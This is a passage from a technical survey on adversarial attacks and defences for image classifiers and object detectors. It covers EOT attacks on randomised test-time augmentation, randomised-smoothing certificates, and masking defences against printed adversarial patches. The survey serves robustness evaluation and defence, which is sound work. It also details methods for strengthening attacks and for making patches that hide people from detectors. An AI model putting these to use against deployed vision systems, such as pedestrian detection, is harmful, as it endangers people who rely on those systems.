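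Sitawarin and colleagues then built the strongest random defence they could from differentiable transformations, tuning its settings by automated search. Like test-time augmentation, it averages the model's class probabilities over several transformed copies of the image. Ordinary EOT lowered its accuracy on Imagenette from 89.04% to 70.79%, which would have made the defence look successful, but the team's improved attack lowered it to 6.34%. An adversarially trained classifier with no random transformations kept 37.10%.

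Part of the improvement came from matching the attack more closely to the defence. Ordinary EOT computes a loss for each copy and averages the losses, whereas the defence averages the copies' outputs before it chooses a label. This difference matters with cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, because its gradient with respect to the correct label's raw score has size $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives that label. A copy with $p = 0.99$ therefore gets a weight of 0.01, and one with $p = 0.05$ gets 0.95, so the attack puts the most weight on copies that already fool the model. The improved attack averages the raw scores first and uses a loss that weights all copies equally. Sitawarin and colleagues attribute its success to the lower variance of its gradients.

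The optimiser mattered at least as much as the new loss. The improved attack adds momentum, a running average of past steps that smooths out random variation. Momentum without the new loss reduced accuracy to 23%, compared with 51% for the new loss and gradient changes without momentum. The full attack needed more than 1,000 steps before accuracy levelled off.

The random defence scored 85.46% under AutoAttack, which Pérez and colleagues used on fixed flips and crops. AutoAttack's component attacks usually stop as soon as the model makes one mistake, but a model with a random defence may give the right answer on the next draw. A high score under AutoAttack is therefore good evidence that a defence using a fixed set of copies is robust, but poor evidence that a random one is.

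### What randomness adds

Attackers can break many random defences without EOT. *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* repeated earlier attacks on five random defences, using one random sample per step instead of many and adjusting the number and size of the steps. Success rates stayed above 96% in every case. The table gives results for two of the five defences and for a separate test of random rotation on 1,000 ImageNet images.

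| Defence of a classifier | Gradient computations and success with EOT | Without EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Input transformations by Guo and colleagues | 30,000; 100% | 1,000; 99.0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 30,000; 100% | 200; 100% |
| Random rotation by up to 90 degrees | 50; 100% | 50; 100% |

An ordinary attack draws a new transformation at each step, so it already averages over transformations across many steps. Expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages over several samples at each step, became worthwhile only when the defence was much more random. Against strong Gaussian noise, an attack with 100 steps and 10 samples per step made the classifier report a chosen label 40.3% of the time, compared with 34.8% for 1,000 steps with one sample per step.

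More randomness creates a problem of its own, which Gao, Shumailov and colleagues (2022), in *Can stochastic pre-processing defenses protect your models?*, explain with a definition. A classifier $F$ is invariant to a set of transformations $t_\theta$ if

$$F(t_\theta(x)) = F(x) \quad \text{for every } \theta \text{ and } x$$

Test-time transformations give no protection to a model that is invariant to them. Yet designers usually train the model on transformed images, because otherwise accuracy suffers, and this training makes it invariant.

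The team illustrates the argument with "images" that are single numbers. The two classes are $-1$ and $+1$, and each number is drawn from a normal distribution centred on its class with a standard deviation of 1. The defence adds a random number with a mean of 1. The table gives the results of the team's formulas when the attacker can shift the input by 0.5 and the random number has a standard deviation of 1.

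| Classifier | Correct without attack | Share of those that stay correct under attack | Correct under attack, out of all inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |
| Random defence, classifier unchanged | 71.1% | 85.7% | 60.9% |
| Random defence, classifier retrained | 76.0% | 83.9% | 63.8% |
| The same, with a majority vote over many draws | 84.1% | 82.2% | 69.1% |

Gao and colleagues measure robustness as in the third column, where the defence helps at first but loses its advantage as retraining and voting restore accuracy. The last column counts all inputs, as robust accuracy usually does, and there the defence never beats the undefended classifier. The defence looks robust in the third column because that column leaves out the harder inputs, which the defence already got wrong before the attack. Gao and colleagues similarly attribute the apparent robustness of such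 defences to the errors the defences introduce.

The same pattern appeared with real images. The team applied up to six of BaRT's transformations to an Imagenette classifier. Training the classifier on transformed images raised its accuracy on unattacked images above 90%, but the attack's success rate rose to nearly 100%.

Detectors commonly train on flipped and rescaled images, so the argument applies to the most common kinds of copy. But it is conclusive only if the detector is perfectly invariant. A model can give the same answer for every copy of an ordinary photograph and still have different gradients for each, so small gains like those Pérez and colleagues measured are still possible.

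### Fixed and random copies

If the defence uses a fixed set of transformed copies, an attacker can compute the exact gradient by running the detector on every copy at each step. A tester can run the same attack and check that it has converged, so the measured robustness is fairly trustworthy, even if it is low.

With random copies, the gradient is only an estimate, and so is the success of the attack. *Stochastic Security* (2020) argues that a fair test should judge a random defence by its expected output,

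$$F(x) = \mathbb{E}_{T(x)}\left[f(T(x))\right]$$

where $T(x)$ is the randomly transformed image. The attacker should use enough samples to approximate $F$ well before declaring that an attack has succeeded. The paper puts the usual number of EOT samples at 10 to 30. That may be too few for a very random defence, and too few samples make the defence look stronger.

Where a single failure can cause harm, average performance is the wrong measure. If a random defence misses an attacked pedestrian in 10% of video frames, independently, the chance of at least one miss in ten frames is 65%. A fixed defence that finds the pedestrian will keep finding them as long as the image stays the same. Sitawarin and colleagues mention the stricter standard, under which any single miss counts as a failure, but did not test it.

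Fixed transformations are also easier to include in adversarial training than random ones. *Augmenting Model Robustness with Transformation-Invariant Attacks* (2019) averages a classifier's outputs over several crops (nine for handwritten digits) and trains the classifier on attacks computed against all the crops together. Random transformations make this harder because good attacks on them take many steps. When Sitawarin and colleagues trained their random defence on 50-step attacks, its robust accuracy on Imagenette rose only from 6.34% to 8.68%. On CIFAR-10 it rose from 29.91% to 41.30%, but the best adversarially trained classifier without random transformations reached 46.89%.

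*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), which broke a range of published defences, concludes that randomness rarely helps unless there is a principled reason to use it. There is no such reason in ordinary test-time augmentation, so a fixed set of augmented copies seems the better default.

### Attackers with less access

Randomness is more useful against attackers who can't compute gradients. An attacker who only sees the model's outputs has to search by trial and error, and randomly transformed copies of the image make each trial less informative. Gao and colleagues accept that this helps against attackers who can make only a few queries, but add that an attacker may be able to work out which transformations the system uses and then, on their own machine, compute the average effect.

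Transfer attackers, who make no queries, can also benefit from transformations. In the segmentation study, perturbations fitted to all three image sizes used by DeepLab v2 transferred better to other networks than those fitted to full size alone. The table shows how much of its ordinary score each network kept.

| Network under attack | Transfer, fitted to full size | Transfer, fitted to three sizes | White-box attack |
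|---|---|---|---|
| FCN8 with a VGG backbone | 84.9% | 78.5% | 15.2% |
| FCN8 with a ResNet backbone | 80.3% | 74.1% | 26.4% |

Transferred attacks were still far weaker than white-box attacks, so a system with private weights is much harder to attack, whether or not it uses augmented copies. But many detectors run on weights that anyone can download, and their users should assume that the attacker has them.

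### Training the copies to disagree

If copies fail together because their gradients are similar, a designer can train the transformations to make the gradients differ. Guesmi and Shafique (2025), in *DRIFT*, do this for ImageNet classifiers. They put four small trainable filters in front of an unchanged classifier and use one, chosen at random, for each prediction. Training rewards correct answers through every filter and penalises what the paper calls gradient consensus:

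$$\Gamma(f_i, f_j; x) = \left(\frac{g_i \cdot g_j}{\|g_i\|\,\|g_j\|}\right)^2$$

Here $g_i$ is the gradient of the loss through filter $f_i$. The expression is the square of the cosine similarity $r$ from the averaging formula, so the method is meant to push $r$ towards zero. Because it keeps the predictions the same and separates only the gradients, it also directly addresses the invariance argument.

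Under an EOT attack with 40 steps and a budget of 4/255, the defended classifiers kept between 48.15% and 56.74% accuracy. On a ResNet-v2, the full method kept 53.78%, but the same filters without the penalties kept only 3.70%, so the penalties clearly affected this attack. The paper also reports accuracy above 60% under EOT combined with BPDA, but that attack should be weaker because it replaces the filters' exact gradients with an approximation.

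These attacks averaged over only five samples per step. Guesmi and Shafique also tried more samples on ViT-B/16, a vision transformer:

| L-infinity budget | 5 samples | 10 samples | 20 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 81.96% | 77.20% | 76.14% |
| 4/255 | 57.62% | 44.39% | 38.57% |
| 8/255 | 37.51% | 24.81% | 18.47% |

At the two larger budgets, accuracy still fell by about six points when the number of samples doubled from 10 to 20, so the figure of over 50% overestimates what the defence can withstand. If each draw picks one of the four filters with equal probability, five draws include all four only 23% of the time. An attacker could instead run all four filters at every step, which takes four passes instead of five and gives an exact average.

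Another obvious test would be the improved attack by Sitawarin and colleagues, which uses momentum and many more steps. The figures so far come from the defence's designers. Nobody broke BaRT until about three years after its original figures were published, so a result from 2025 needs to be tested with independent attacks before anyone relies on it. The paper tests only classifiers, and a detector would also need filters that separate the gradients for every object.

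### Testing a detector with copies

None of these studies attacked a detector's merged output. EOT does work on detectors. The 2019 review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* describes an attack on Faster R-CNN that averages over region proposals. That attack makes a perturbation reliable against an ordinary detector, but it doesn't show how much protection extra copies of the image add.

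A sound test would have to design the attack for the merging rule. Let $s_i$ be the score of the best box for one object in copy $i$, or zero if that copy has no box for the object. The table shows which score determines whether the object appears in the merged output of five copies. In its example, an attack has reduced the scores to 0.8, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1.

| Merging rule | Deciding score | In the example |
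|---|---|---|
| Pooled NMS | Highest $s_i$ | 0.8 |
| Weighted boxes fusion, one box per copy | Mean of all $s_i$ | 0.28 |
| Majority vote | Third-highest $s_i$ | 0.2 |
| Unanimous vote | Lowest $s_i$ | 0.1 |

Plain EOT lowers the average score across copies, which suits an attack on weighted boxes fusion. Under pooled NMS, the object in the example is still detected because one copy scores 0.8, so the attack should concentrate on that copy. A tester who used plain EOT might therefore overestimate how robust pooled NMS is to a better attack. Plain EOT is even less suited to fabricating objects under pooled NMS, because a false box in any one copy is enough, and spreading the effort over all five wastes most of it.

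The rest of the test follows from the failures described above:

1. Begin with a well-tuned ordinary attack, and compare attacks that use the same number of gradient computations.
2. Use exact gradients for every transformation that has them. For the others, try several approximations and keep the most damaging.
3. Increase the number of steps, and of samples if the copies are random, until AP stops falling.
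4. Test attacked images on fresh random copies several times, and state whether one failure counts as a success for the attacker.
5. Run vanishing, fabrication and mislabelling attacks separately, and report missed objects and false boxes as well as AP.
6. Add an attack that uses no gradients, and check that a very large budget reduces AP to almost zero.

An evaluation should report the defended detector's lowest AP under any of these attacks, alongside the AP of the detector without augmentation under a white-box attack designed for it. The difference between the two is the protection that augmentation adds.

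Testing the defence against an attacker who knows the transformations takes a lot of computation. With six copies of each image, an attack of 1,000 steps needs 6,000 gradient computations per image. If each takes 50 milliseconds, the attack takes five minutes per image and about 42 hours for 500 images, whereas a ten-step attack on the undefended detector takes half a second per image. When computing power is limited, it is better to use fewer images than fewer steps, because fewer images widen the margin of error, but stopping the attack too early makes the defence look stronger than it is.

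## Noisy copies, the median and guaranteed bounds

Testing a defence with attacks can only show that those attacks failed. A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within a stated size limit can change the output by more than a certain amount. Randomised smoothing provides such certificates. It runs an unchanged model on many copies of an image, each with fresh Gaussian noise, and merges the outputs. It is therefore a form of test-time augmentation, but it needs hundreds or thousands of copies.

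### How noise limits an attack

Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the noise added to each pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose a classifier answers "cat" for a share $p$ of the noisy copies of an image. An attacker then changes the image by an L2 length of at most $\epsilon$. As Kumar and Goldstein (2021), in *Center Smoothing*, explain, the share of noisy copies labelled "cat" is still at least

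$$p_\epsilon = \Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse.

The noise turns the image into a cloud of copies with a spread of $\sigma$ in every direction. The perturbation shifts this cloud by at most $\epsilon$ in one direction. If $\epsilon$ is small compared with $\sigma$, the old and new clouds largely overlap, so the model receives similar copies and its outputs have a similar distribution.

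With $\sigma = 0.25$ and $\epsilon = 0.36$, a share of 99% can fall to 81% at worst, so "cat" keeps its majority. A share of 90% can fall to 44%, so it may not. *Position* (2025) gives the usual formula for the largest budget at which the answer is safe:

$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_1) - \Phi^{-1}(p_2)\right)$$

Here $p_1$ is a cautious low estimate of the winning class's share, and $p_2$ is a cautious high estimate of the runner-up's. If $p_1$ is 90% and $p_2$ is 10%, the radius is 0.32 at this noise level.

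The attacker may know the model, the noise level and the merging rule, but not the exact noise the system will draw, because knowing it would let them fit a perturbation to those particular copies.

### The mean and the median

Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Detection as Regression*, extended smoothing to object detectors. The obvious approach is to average each box coordinate over the noisy copies, but this gives very loose bounds. If a coordinate can lie anywhere between $l$ and $u$ and its average is $g(x)$, the average after an attack lies between the two values of

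$$l + (u-l)\,\Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}\left(\frac{g(x)-l}{u-l}\right) \pm \frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\right)$$

Suppose a detector places the left edge of a car at pixel 320 on average across noisy copies of an image 640 pixels wide. With the same noise and budget as before, the formula guarantees only that this average stays between 48 and 592. The range is the same whether the positions predicted from the copies are identical or vary widely, because the formula uses only their average.

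Averages are vulnerable because a few extreme values can move them. Suppose the detector puts the edge at 320 in 99% of the noisy copies and at 0 in the other 1%, for an average of about 317. An attack within the budget could raise the share of zeros to 19%, which would lower the average to about 260 but leave the median at 320.

Chiang and colleagues therefore use the median, and they prove a bound for any percentile. Let $h_p(x)$ be the value below which a share $p$ of the outputs fall when the detector runs on noisy copies of $x$. For every perturbation $\delta$ shorter than $\epsilon$,

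$$h_{\underline{p}}(x) \le h_p(x+\delta) \le h_{\overline{p}}(x), \qquad \underline{p} = \Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \tfrac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\right), \quad \overline{p} = \Phi\left(\Phi^{-1}(p) + \tfrac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\right)$$

The full statement defines upper and lower versions of $h_p$ to handle outputs that jump between separate values. For the median, $p = 0.5$ and $\Phi^{-1}(p) = 0$. With noise $\sigma = 0.25$ and a budget $\epsilon = 0.36$, $\epsilon/\sigma = 1.44$, so the bounds are roughly the 7.5th and 92.5th percentiles of the outputs on the original image.

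The proof applies the classifier result to the yes-or-no question of whether a noisy copy puts an edge at or below a given position. Suppose the copies place the car's left edge around 320 pixels with a standard deviation of 3. The 92.5th percentile is then about 324, meaning 92.5% of the copies put the edge there or lower. An attack within the budget can lower this share to 50% but no further, so the median of the attacked copies is still at or below 324. The same argument in the other direction gives a lower bound of 316.

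A system has to estimate these percentiles from a limited number of copies. Chiang and colleagues used 2,000 copies and wanted 99.999% confidence in each bound. By the binomial distribution, this widens the bounds to roughly the 5th and 95th percentiles, or 315 and 325 for the car.

### From noisy detections to one list

The lemma applies to a single number, whereas a detector returns a list of boxes whose length and order can vary between copies. Chiang and colleagues convert each list into a fixed-length one. They treat the detector, including NMS, as a black box and don't retrain it:

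1. Make 2,000 copies of the image, each with its own Gaussian noise.
2. Remove most of the noise from each copy with a separate denoising network.
3. Run the detector on each denoised copy.
4. Put the boxes from each copy into bins by class, by location (a grid of three by three cells) or by both.
5. Sort the boxes within each bin, either by objectness score or by the position of their centres, and fill any unused slots with infinity.
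6. For each slot, take the median over all copies of each of the four coordinates and the label.
7. Read the lower and upper bounds from the two outer percentiles.

The proof still holds when a denoiser is added because it applies to any model that takes the noisy copies as input, and the denoiser and detector together count as one such model.

Binning and sorting replace the IoU matching that other merging rules use. Suppose a scene contains, from left to right, a car, a dog and a person, and the detector finds the dog in only half of the copies. In a single sorted list, the second slot would hold the dog in some copies and the person in others, so its bounds would have to cover both. With one bin per class, the missing dog doesn't affect the bounds for the car or the person. With location-based bins, however, an object near the border of two grid cells may switch bins from copy to copy.

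Because empty slots count as infinity, the median also determines whether a box exists. This is equivalent to a majority vote, and the result is guaranteed when the majority is large enough. The table gives the thresholds for a budget of 0.36, before allowing for sampling error.

| Share of noisy copies that fill the slot | Without an attack | Under any attack within the budget |
|---|---|---|
| Over 92.5% | Box reported | Box still reported |
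| 50% to 92.5% | Box reported | Box may vanish |
| 7.5% to 50% | No box | False box may appear |
| Under 7.5% | No box | Still no box |

One merging rule therefore covers both vanishing and fabrication, though only for slots on which the noisy copies agree strongly.

### The worst box within the bounds

Chiang and colleagues use the bounds on a box's four coordinates to check whether the detection is still good enough. They count it as certifiably correct if its label cannot change and every box within the bounds has an IoU of at least 0.5 with the true box.

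Finding the lowest IoU only requires checking 16 boxes, one for each combination of a lower or upper bound on the four coordinates. *Verification for Object Detection* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2024) shows that, with the other three edges fixed, moving an edge away from its true position never raises the IoU, so the worst case always lies at an end of each range. If the bounds are so wide that the left edge could pass the right edge, the lowest IoU is zero.

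Suppose the true box is 100 pixels square and each edge may move by 10 pixels in either direction. If all four edges move outwards, the IoU is 0.69. If the box slides diagonally, it is 0.68. In the worst case, all four edges move inwards, which leaves a box 80 pixels square and an IoU of 0.64, and the detection still passes.

For an object 40 pixels square, the same bounds allow a box only 20 pixels square, with an IoU of 0.25, so the detection fails. A square box passes only if each edge stays within about 15% of the object's width. This limit is 15 pixels for the larger object and 6 for the smaller one, so small objects are much harder to certify.

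### Results on COCO

Chiang and colleagues tested the method on 5,000 COCO images with a budget of 0.36 and 2,000 copies per image. AP here counts a box as correct at an IoU of 0.5, and certified AP is the lowest AP that any attack within the budget could cause.

| Detector | Ordinary AP | AP after smoothing | Certified AP |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 48.66% | 31.93% | 4.21% |
| Mask R-CNN | 51.28% | 30.53% | 1.67% |
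| Faster R-CNN | 50.47% | 29.89% | 1.54% |

Smoothing reduces YOLOv3's accuracy on unattacked images by about a third and provides only weak guarantees against attack. The two-stage detectors were more accurate than YOLOv3 before smoothing but less accurate after it, which the paper calls surprising.

Part of the drop in ordinary AP may come from how the team measured it. Binning makes a full precision-recall curve difficult to compute, so they used only five objectness thresholds and added up the area under the resulting steps, which underestimates AP. If the figures for the ordinary detectors come from full curves, as is usual, the true drop from smoothing is somewhat smaller than the one in the table.

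Each part of the pipeline mattered. The next table shows results for YOLOv3 with boxes sorted by location, as AP followed by certified AP.

| Bins | With denoiser | Without denoiser |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.51%, 1.24% | 5.85%, 0.14% |
| By class | 29.75%, 3.32% | 8.58%, 0.32% |
| By location | 28.90%, 2.67% | 8.03%, 0.32% |
| By both | 32.04%, 4.18% | 9.49%, 0.44% |

Denoising made the largest difference, adding about 20 points of AP on average. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.25, or about 64 of the 255 brightness levels, and YOLOv3 had not been trained on images this noisy. Using both kinds of bin added about 10 points of AP and 3 points of certified AP. Sorting by location instead of objectness added 1.4 to 4.5 points of AP. With this change, certified AP rose or stayed the same except with location bins alone, where it fell from 3.23% to 2.67%.

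The certified AP of about 4% also doesn't show that the guarantee is considerably better against vanishing than against fabrication. At an objectness threshold of 0.8, the best version of the smoothed YOLOv3 found 20.87% of the objects and was certain to find 11.44% under any attack within the budget, so more than half of its correct detections were safe. But certified precision was only 29.73%, compared with 91.93% without an attack, because the calculation must count every false box an attacker might be able to create.

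The L2 budget of 0.36 is also very small. The L-infinity budget of the TOG attacks allows an L2 length about 45 times as large in an image of 300 by 300 pixels. Spread evenly over an image of 640 by 480 pixels, a change of length 0.36 alters each value by a tenth of one brightness level. If pixel values must be whole numbers, the attacker can change about 8,400 of the 921,600 values by one level each.

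On the first 500 images, the team measured how the guarantee weakens as the budget grows. At an objectness threshold of 0.8, precision without an attack was 89.30% and recall was 16.07%.

| L2 budget | Percentiles that bound the median | Certified precision | Certified recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 34.5th and 65.5th | 63.13% | 13.46% |
| 0.25 | 15.9th and 84.1th | 41.39% | 10.79% |
| 0.36 | 7.5th and 92.5th | 28.86% | 9.10% |
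| 0.50 | 2.3th and 97.7th | 15.82% | 6.78% |

At this noise level, 2,000 copies can't give a useful bound beyond a budget of about 0.63, even if every copy gives the same result. Beyond that budget, the bound requires a percentile so extreme that the highest of 2,000 values may fall below it. More noise would raise this limit but also make objects harder to detect.

### How loose the bound is

A certificate bounds the damage an attack could do in theory, but real attacks may do much less. Chiang and colleagues attacked their best smoothed detector with DAG, the mislabelling attack by Xie and colleagues, and recall fell by only 1.1%. They conclude that the bound is probably quite loose.

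The bounds are probably somewhat loose. The lemma allows for a detector whose output depends only on the direction in which the attacker moves the image, and a real detector is unlikely to behave like that. The method also bounds each coordinate separately and then combines the worst value of each, even though a single perturbation may not be able to move all four edges that far at once.

But the attack was too weak to show how loose the bound is. It took 20 steps and estimated each gradient from five noisy copies. *Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection* reports that the original DAG experiments allowed up to 150 steps. Attacks on randomised defences for classifiers also needed far more steps and samples to reach full strength.

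The test also lacks a control, because the paper doesn't report what the same attack does to YOLOv3 without smoothing. Other results suggest that small L2 budgets can do serious damage. In *LipSSD*, Lébé, Prudent and colleagues (2026) ran DAG for 100 steps with a budget of 1.0 on FCOS, an ordinary one-stage detector. Its mAP on KITTI, a set of driving images, fell from 78.7% to 37.3%. That result can't replace the missing control, because the detector is different and the budget is almost three times as large as in the smoothing test.

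DAG also changes labels and does not try to create false boxes, which recall would not count anyway. The certificate is weakest on precision, so the experiment did not test the largest gap between theory and practice. A peer reviewer had asked for results from a powerful attack, ideally one designed for this defence (NeurIPS review page for *Detection as Regression*, 2020). A fair test would need a fabrication attack aimed at the slots that already contain a box in nearly half of the noisy copies.

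### Better denoisers and fewer copies

Since denoising contributed most to the COCO results, a better denoiser is the obvious improvement. *Towards Better Certified Segmentation via Diffusion Models* (2023) uses diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, to clean the copies before segmentation. Certified mean IoU was on average 14 points higher than with earlier methods. The paper also cites theoretical results showing that randomised smoothing cannot give large certified radii, so there is a limit to how much a better denoiser can help.

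A denoiser can cause problems because its output differs slightly from the photographs the model was trained on. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) trains a classifier to tolerate these differences and reports higher certified accuracy on three datasets, including ImageNet. Training a detector this way would give up one advantage of Chiang and colleagues' method, which works with any detector without retraining.

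Reducing the number of copies is harder. For a budget of 0.36 and 99.999% confidence, the upper bound needs at least 148 copies, even if they all agree. Ordinary test-time augmentation uses about six. With six noisy copies, the highest value has only a 37% chance of reaching the 92.5th percentile, so the result guarantees almost nothing. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) aims to speed up certification for classifiers. It also finds that certified radii under L-infinity budgets remain small, which it attributes to theoretical limits.

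### Certifying the overlap directly

Kumar and Goldstein's center smoothing bounds the change in the box as a whole instead of bounding its four coordinates separately. The method works with any distance between outputs that obeys the triangle inequality, and for boxes they use $1 - \mathrm{IoU}$. The ideal output is the centre of the smallest ball that contains at least half of the noisy outputs. In practice, the method picks the noisy output with the smallest median distance to the others.

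It then draws a second set of copies and finds a distance $R$ from the chosen box within which nearly all of their boxes fall. For any perturbation within the budget, the new output is at most $3R$ from the old one. The factor would be 2 if the method could find the exact centre.

They tested this on MTCNN, a face detector, using 5,000 copies to choose each box and 10,000 to certify it. For budgets from 0.1 to 0.5, with the budget set to twice the noise level, the median image had a guaranteed IoU of at least 0.8 between the boxes before and after an attack. By their formulas, this requires all but about five of the 10,000 noisy boxes to lie within $R$ of the chosen one.

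This result looks far better than 4% certified AP, but it comes from a much easier task. The experiment used 50 photographs of faces and certified one box in each. It compared the box the detector drew under attack with the one it drew before the attack, not with the true position of the face, so a wrong box could also pass. For a street scene, the method would still need a way to match several objects across the noisy copies.

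### Certificates without smoothing

Formal verification proves a property of the original network by calculating every output it could produce for a given range of inputs. Cohen and colleagues use existing software to bound each box coordinate, then calculate the lowest possible IoU exactly. They tested small networks on handwritten digits and airport runways. These networks output only the four coordinates of a single box, so there were no class labels to certify and no NMS. The noise could change each pixel value by at most 0.002, or half a brightness level.

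Liu, Chi and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Certifying the Full YOLO Pipeline* that even basic calculations of this kind could need more than 5,000 gigabytes of memory for a full-size YOLO network. Their own method estimates the range of the network's outputs from random perturbations, then checks whether NMS could delete the object's box anywhere in that range. They report that it gives tighter IoU bounds than existing methods and needs far fewer samples.

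That is a different kind of guarantee. It gives high confidence that the detector still finds the object in, say, 99% of randomly perturbed images, but an attacker can look for a perturbation in the other 1%. Random changes are much less harmful than optimised ones, as the shuffling test by Xie and colleagues showed, so the method suits sensor noise better than deliberate attacks.

*COMMIT* (2024) uses smoothing to derive lower bounds on confidence and IoU for 3D object detectors that combine several sensors. The bounds apply to semantic transformations of the scene, not to arbitrary changes in pixel values.

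A Lipschitz constraint, built into a network, limits how much the output can change for a given change in the image. It can also certify a classifier in a single pass, without noisy copies. Lébé and colleagues built such constraints into most of an SSD detector, but they did not constrain the part that predicts box coordinates, and they do not claim a certificate. In July 2026 they still described certified defences for object detection as being "at an early stage", and named IoU matching, NMS and box regression as the main obstacles.

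## Masked and cropped copies against adversarial patches

Flips, rescaling and colour changes leave an adversarial patch in every copy of the image. If the patch works in all of them, no merging rule can recover the object it hides. A defence can instead blank out a different part of the image in each copy, so that at least one copy contains no patch. The merging rule then has to keep an object even if the detector finds it in only a few copies.

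### Why printed patches survive ordinary transformations

A printed patch has to work at different distances and angles and in different light, so its designer plans for these changes. Wu, Lim and colleagues (2019), in *Making an Invisibility Cloak*, made patches that hide people and printed them on posters and shirts. At each training step they took a batch of COCO photographs, pasted the patch onto every person the detector found, and adjusted the patch to reduce

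$$L(P) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta, I} \sum_i \max\{S_i(R_\theta(I, P)) + 1,\; 0\}^2$$

$P$ is the patch and $I$ is a random photograph. The function $R_\theta$ scales the patch to fit each person and applies random changes $\theta$ to its brightness, contrast, rotation, position and shear. $S_i$ is the score of candidate box $i$, which is positive when the detector detects an object there. The sum covers all candidate boxes because NMS would otherwise replace a suppressed box with one of its neighbours. This is expectation over transformation (EOT) applied to a patch.

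The random changes used to train the patch are much the same as those in ordinary test-time augmentation, so a smaller or brighter copy of the image resembles conditions in which the patch already works. Blurring is unlikely to help much either, because the training includes a small penalty that keeps the patch smooth.

On YOLOv2, the patch lowered AP for people from 63.6% to 10.7%. A plain grey patch lowered it only to 48.0%, so most of the damage came from the pattern rather than from covering part of the person. The same patch lowered the AP of a Faster R-CNN from 82.2% to 21.5%, although that detector was not used to train the patch.

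The patches were less effective in the real world, but sweatshirts with the YOLOv2 pattern still hid the wearer from that detector about half the time. *3D Invisible Cloak* (2020) also accounts for wrinkles, curved surfaces and partly covered patterns. It reports success rates against YOLOv2 of up to 100% in static physical tests and 77% in dynamic ones.

Wu and colleagues did not test their patches against test-time augmentation, but some of their results suggest it might help a little. They attribute most of the loss of effectiveness between digital and printed patches to the camera's processing, pixelation and compression, so some changes to the image weaken a patch. A poster held upside down also worked poorly. They did not include mirror images in the training transformations, so flipping a copy may weaken a patch more than rescaling it does. But an attacker could easily add flips to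 the training. Some of the shirts combined the pattern with its reflection to fill the fabric, and this did not make them less effective.

### Copies that hide part of the image

If a defender knew that the patch was 32 pixels square, they could try a mask of that size in every position, and one of the masks would cover it. In practice the size and shape are unknown. Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues (2022), in *ObjectSeeker*, solve this with masks that hide everything on one side of a line. Their defence uses an unchanged detector and works as follows:

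1. Draw $k$ evenly spaced vertical lines and $k$ horizontal lines across the image. The default is $k = 30$.
2. For each line, blank out everything on one side and run the detector on the rest, then do the same with the other side. This gives $4k$ masked copies.
3. Run the detector on the original image too. With 30 lines in each direction, the total is 121 passes.
4. Discard any box from a masked copy if more than 60% of its area lies inside a box of the same class from the original image.
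5. Group the remaining masked boxes by overlap and merge each group into one box that covers all its members.
6. Report the merged boxes together with every box from the original image.

A masked copy shows the detector the same pixels as a crop that has not been enlarged. Unlike random crops, however, the set of masked copies is systematic, so wherever the patch is, lines near its edges separate it from the rest of the image.

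Suppose an image is 620 pixels square, so the lines are 20 pixels apart. A person fills a box 100 pixels wide and 400 tall, and wears a patch 60 pixels square in the middle of the chest. The top of the patch is 100 pixels below the top of the head. One masked copy shows everything above the patch, including the head and shoulders. Another shows everything below it, which is 60% of the person's box. The copies that keep only the left or right side each show a strip of the person 20 pixels wide, which the detector will probably miss. If the detector recognises the lower body, the person appears in the output, even if the patch makes the detector miss them in the original image.

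On an ordinary image, the same copies produce many duplicates. The detector finds the whole person in the original and perhaps only the head and shoulders in a masked copy. The IoU of these two boxes is 0.25, so NMS would probably report two people. The filter in step 4 instead measures how much of the *masked* box lies inside the other one. Here all of it does, so the filter removes the duplicate. Xiang and colleagues found very low precision without this filtering and merging. They also require masked boxes to have a high score, at least 0.8 for one of their detectors on PASCAL VOC, because a false box in any one of 120 copies could otherwise reach the output.

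### When detection is guaranteed

If a mask hides the whole patch, the attacker controls none of the remaining pixels. The detector's output on that copy therefore doesn't depend on what the patch looks like, so even an attacker who knows the entire defence can't change it.

The attacker can still interfere with the filter. The patch is visible in the original image, where it could create a false box that covers the good masked box and causes the filter to discard it. Xiang and colleagues prove that this does not matter if

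$$\frac{\tau\,|b_m| - |b_m \setminus b|}{|b|} > T$$

where $b$ is the object's true box, $b_m$ is the masked box, vertical bars denote area, and $b_m \setminus b$ is the part of the masked box that lies outside the object. The filter threshold $\tau$ is 0.6, and $T$ is the share of the object that the final box must cover.

A false box removes the masked box only if it covers more than 60% of it. Even if it covers all of the masked box that lies outside the object, it must also cover part of the object to pass 60%. So either the masked box remains, or the box that replaced it also marks the object and has the right class.

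In the example, suppose the masked box fits the visible lower body exactly, so that it covers 24,000 pixels and lies entirely inside the person's 40,000-pixel box. The left side of the condition is $0.6 \times 24{,}000/40{,}000 = 0.36$, so the final box is certain to cover more than a third of the person. This guarantee is for one patch position, and an object counts as certified only if it meets the condition for every position the attacker could choose.

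The main results use $T = 0$, so any overlap with the object is enough. The condition then requires only that more than 40% of the masked box lies on the object. A box around a person's foot or one that fills the whole image would count. Such a box may be enough to make a vehicle brake, but a robot steering around obstacles needs the obstacles' boundaries.

The table shows results for a square patch that covers 1% of the image. Certified recall is the share of all objects that pass the test, with the detector set to find 80% of objects in ordinary images (60% for COCO). AP uses an IoU threshold of 0.5. A patch is "far" if it is more than 10% of the image's width and height from the object.

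| Detector and dataset | Ordinary AP, undefended | Ordinary AP, ObjectSeeker | Certified recall, far patch | Certified recall, close patch | Certified recall, patch on the object |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOR, PASCAL VOC | 94.3% | 92.9% | 58.9% | 46.7% | 18.0% |
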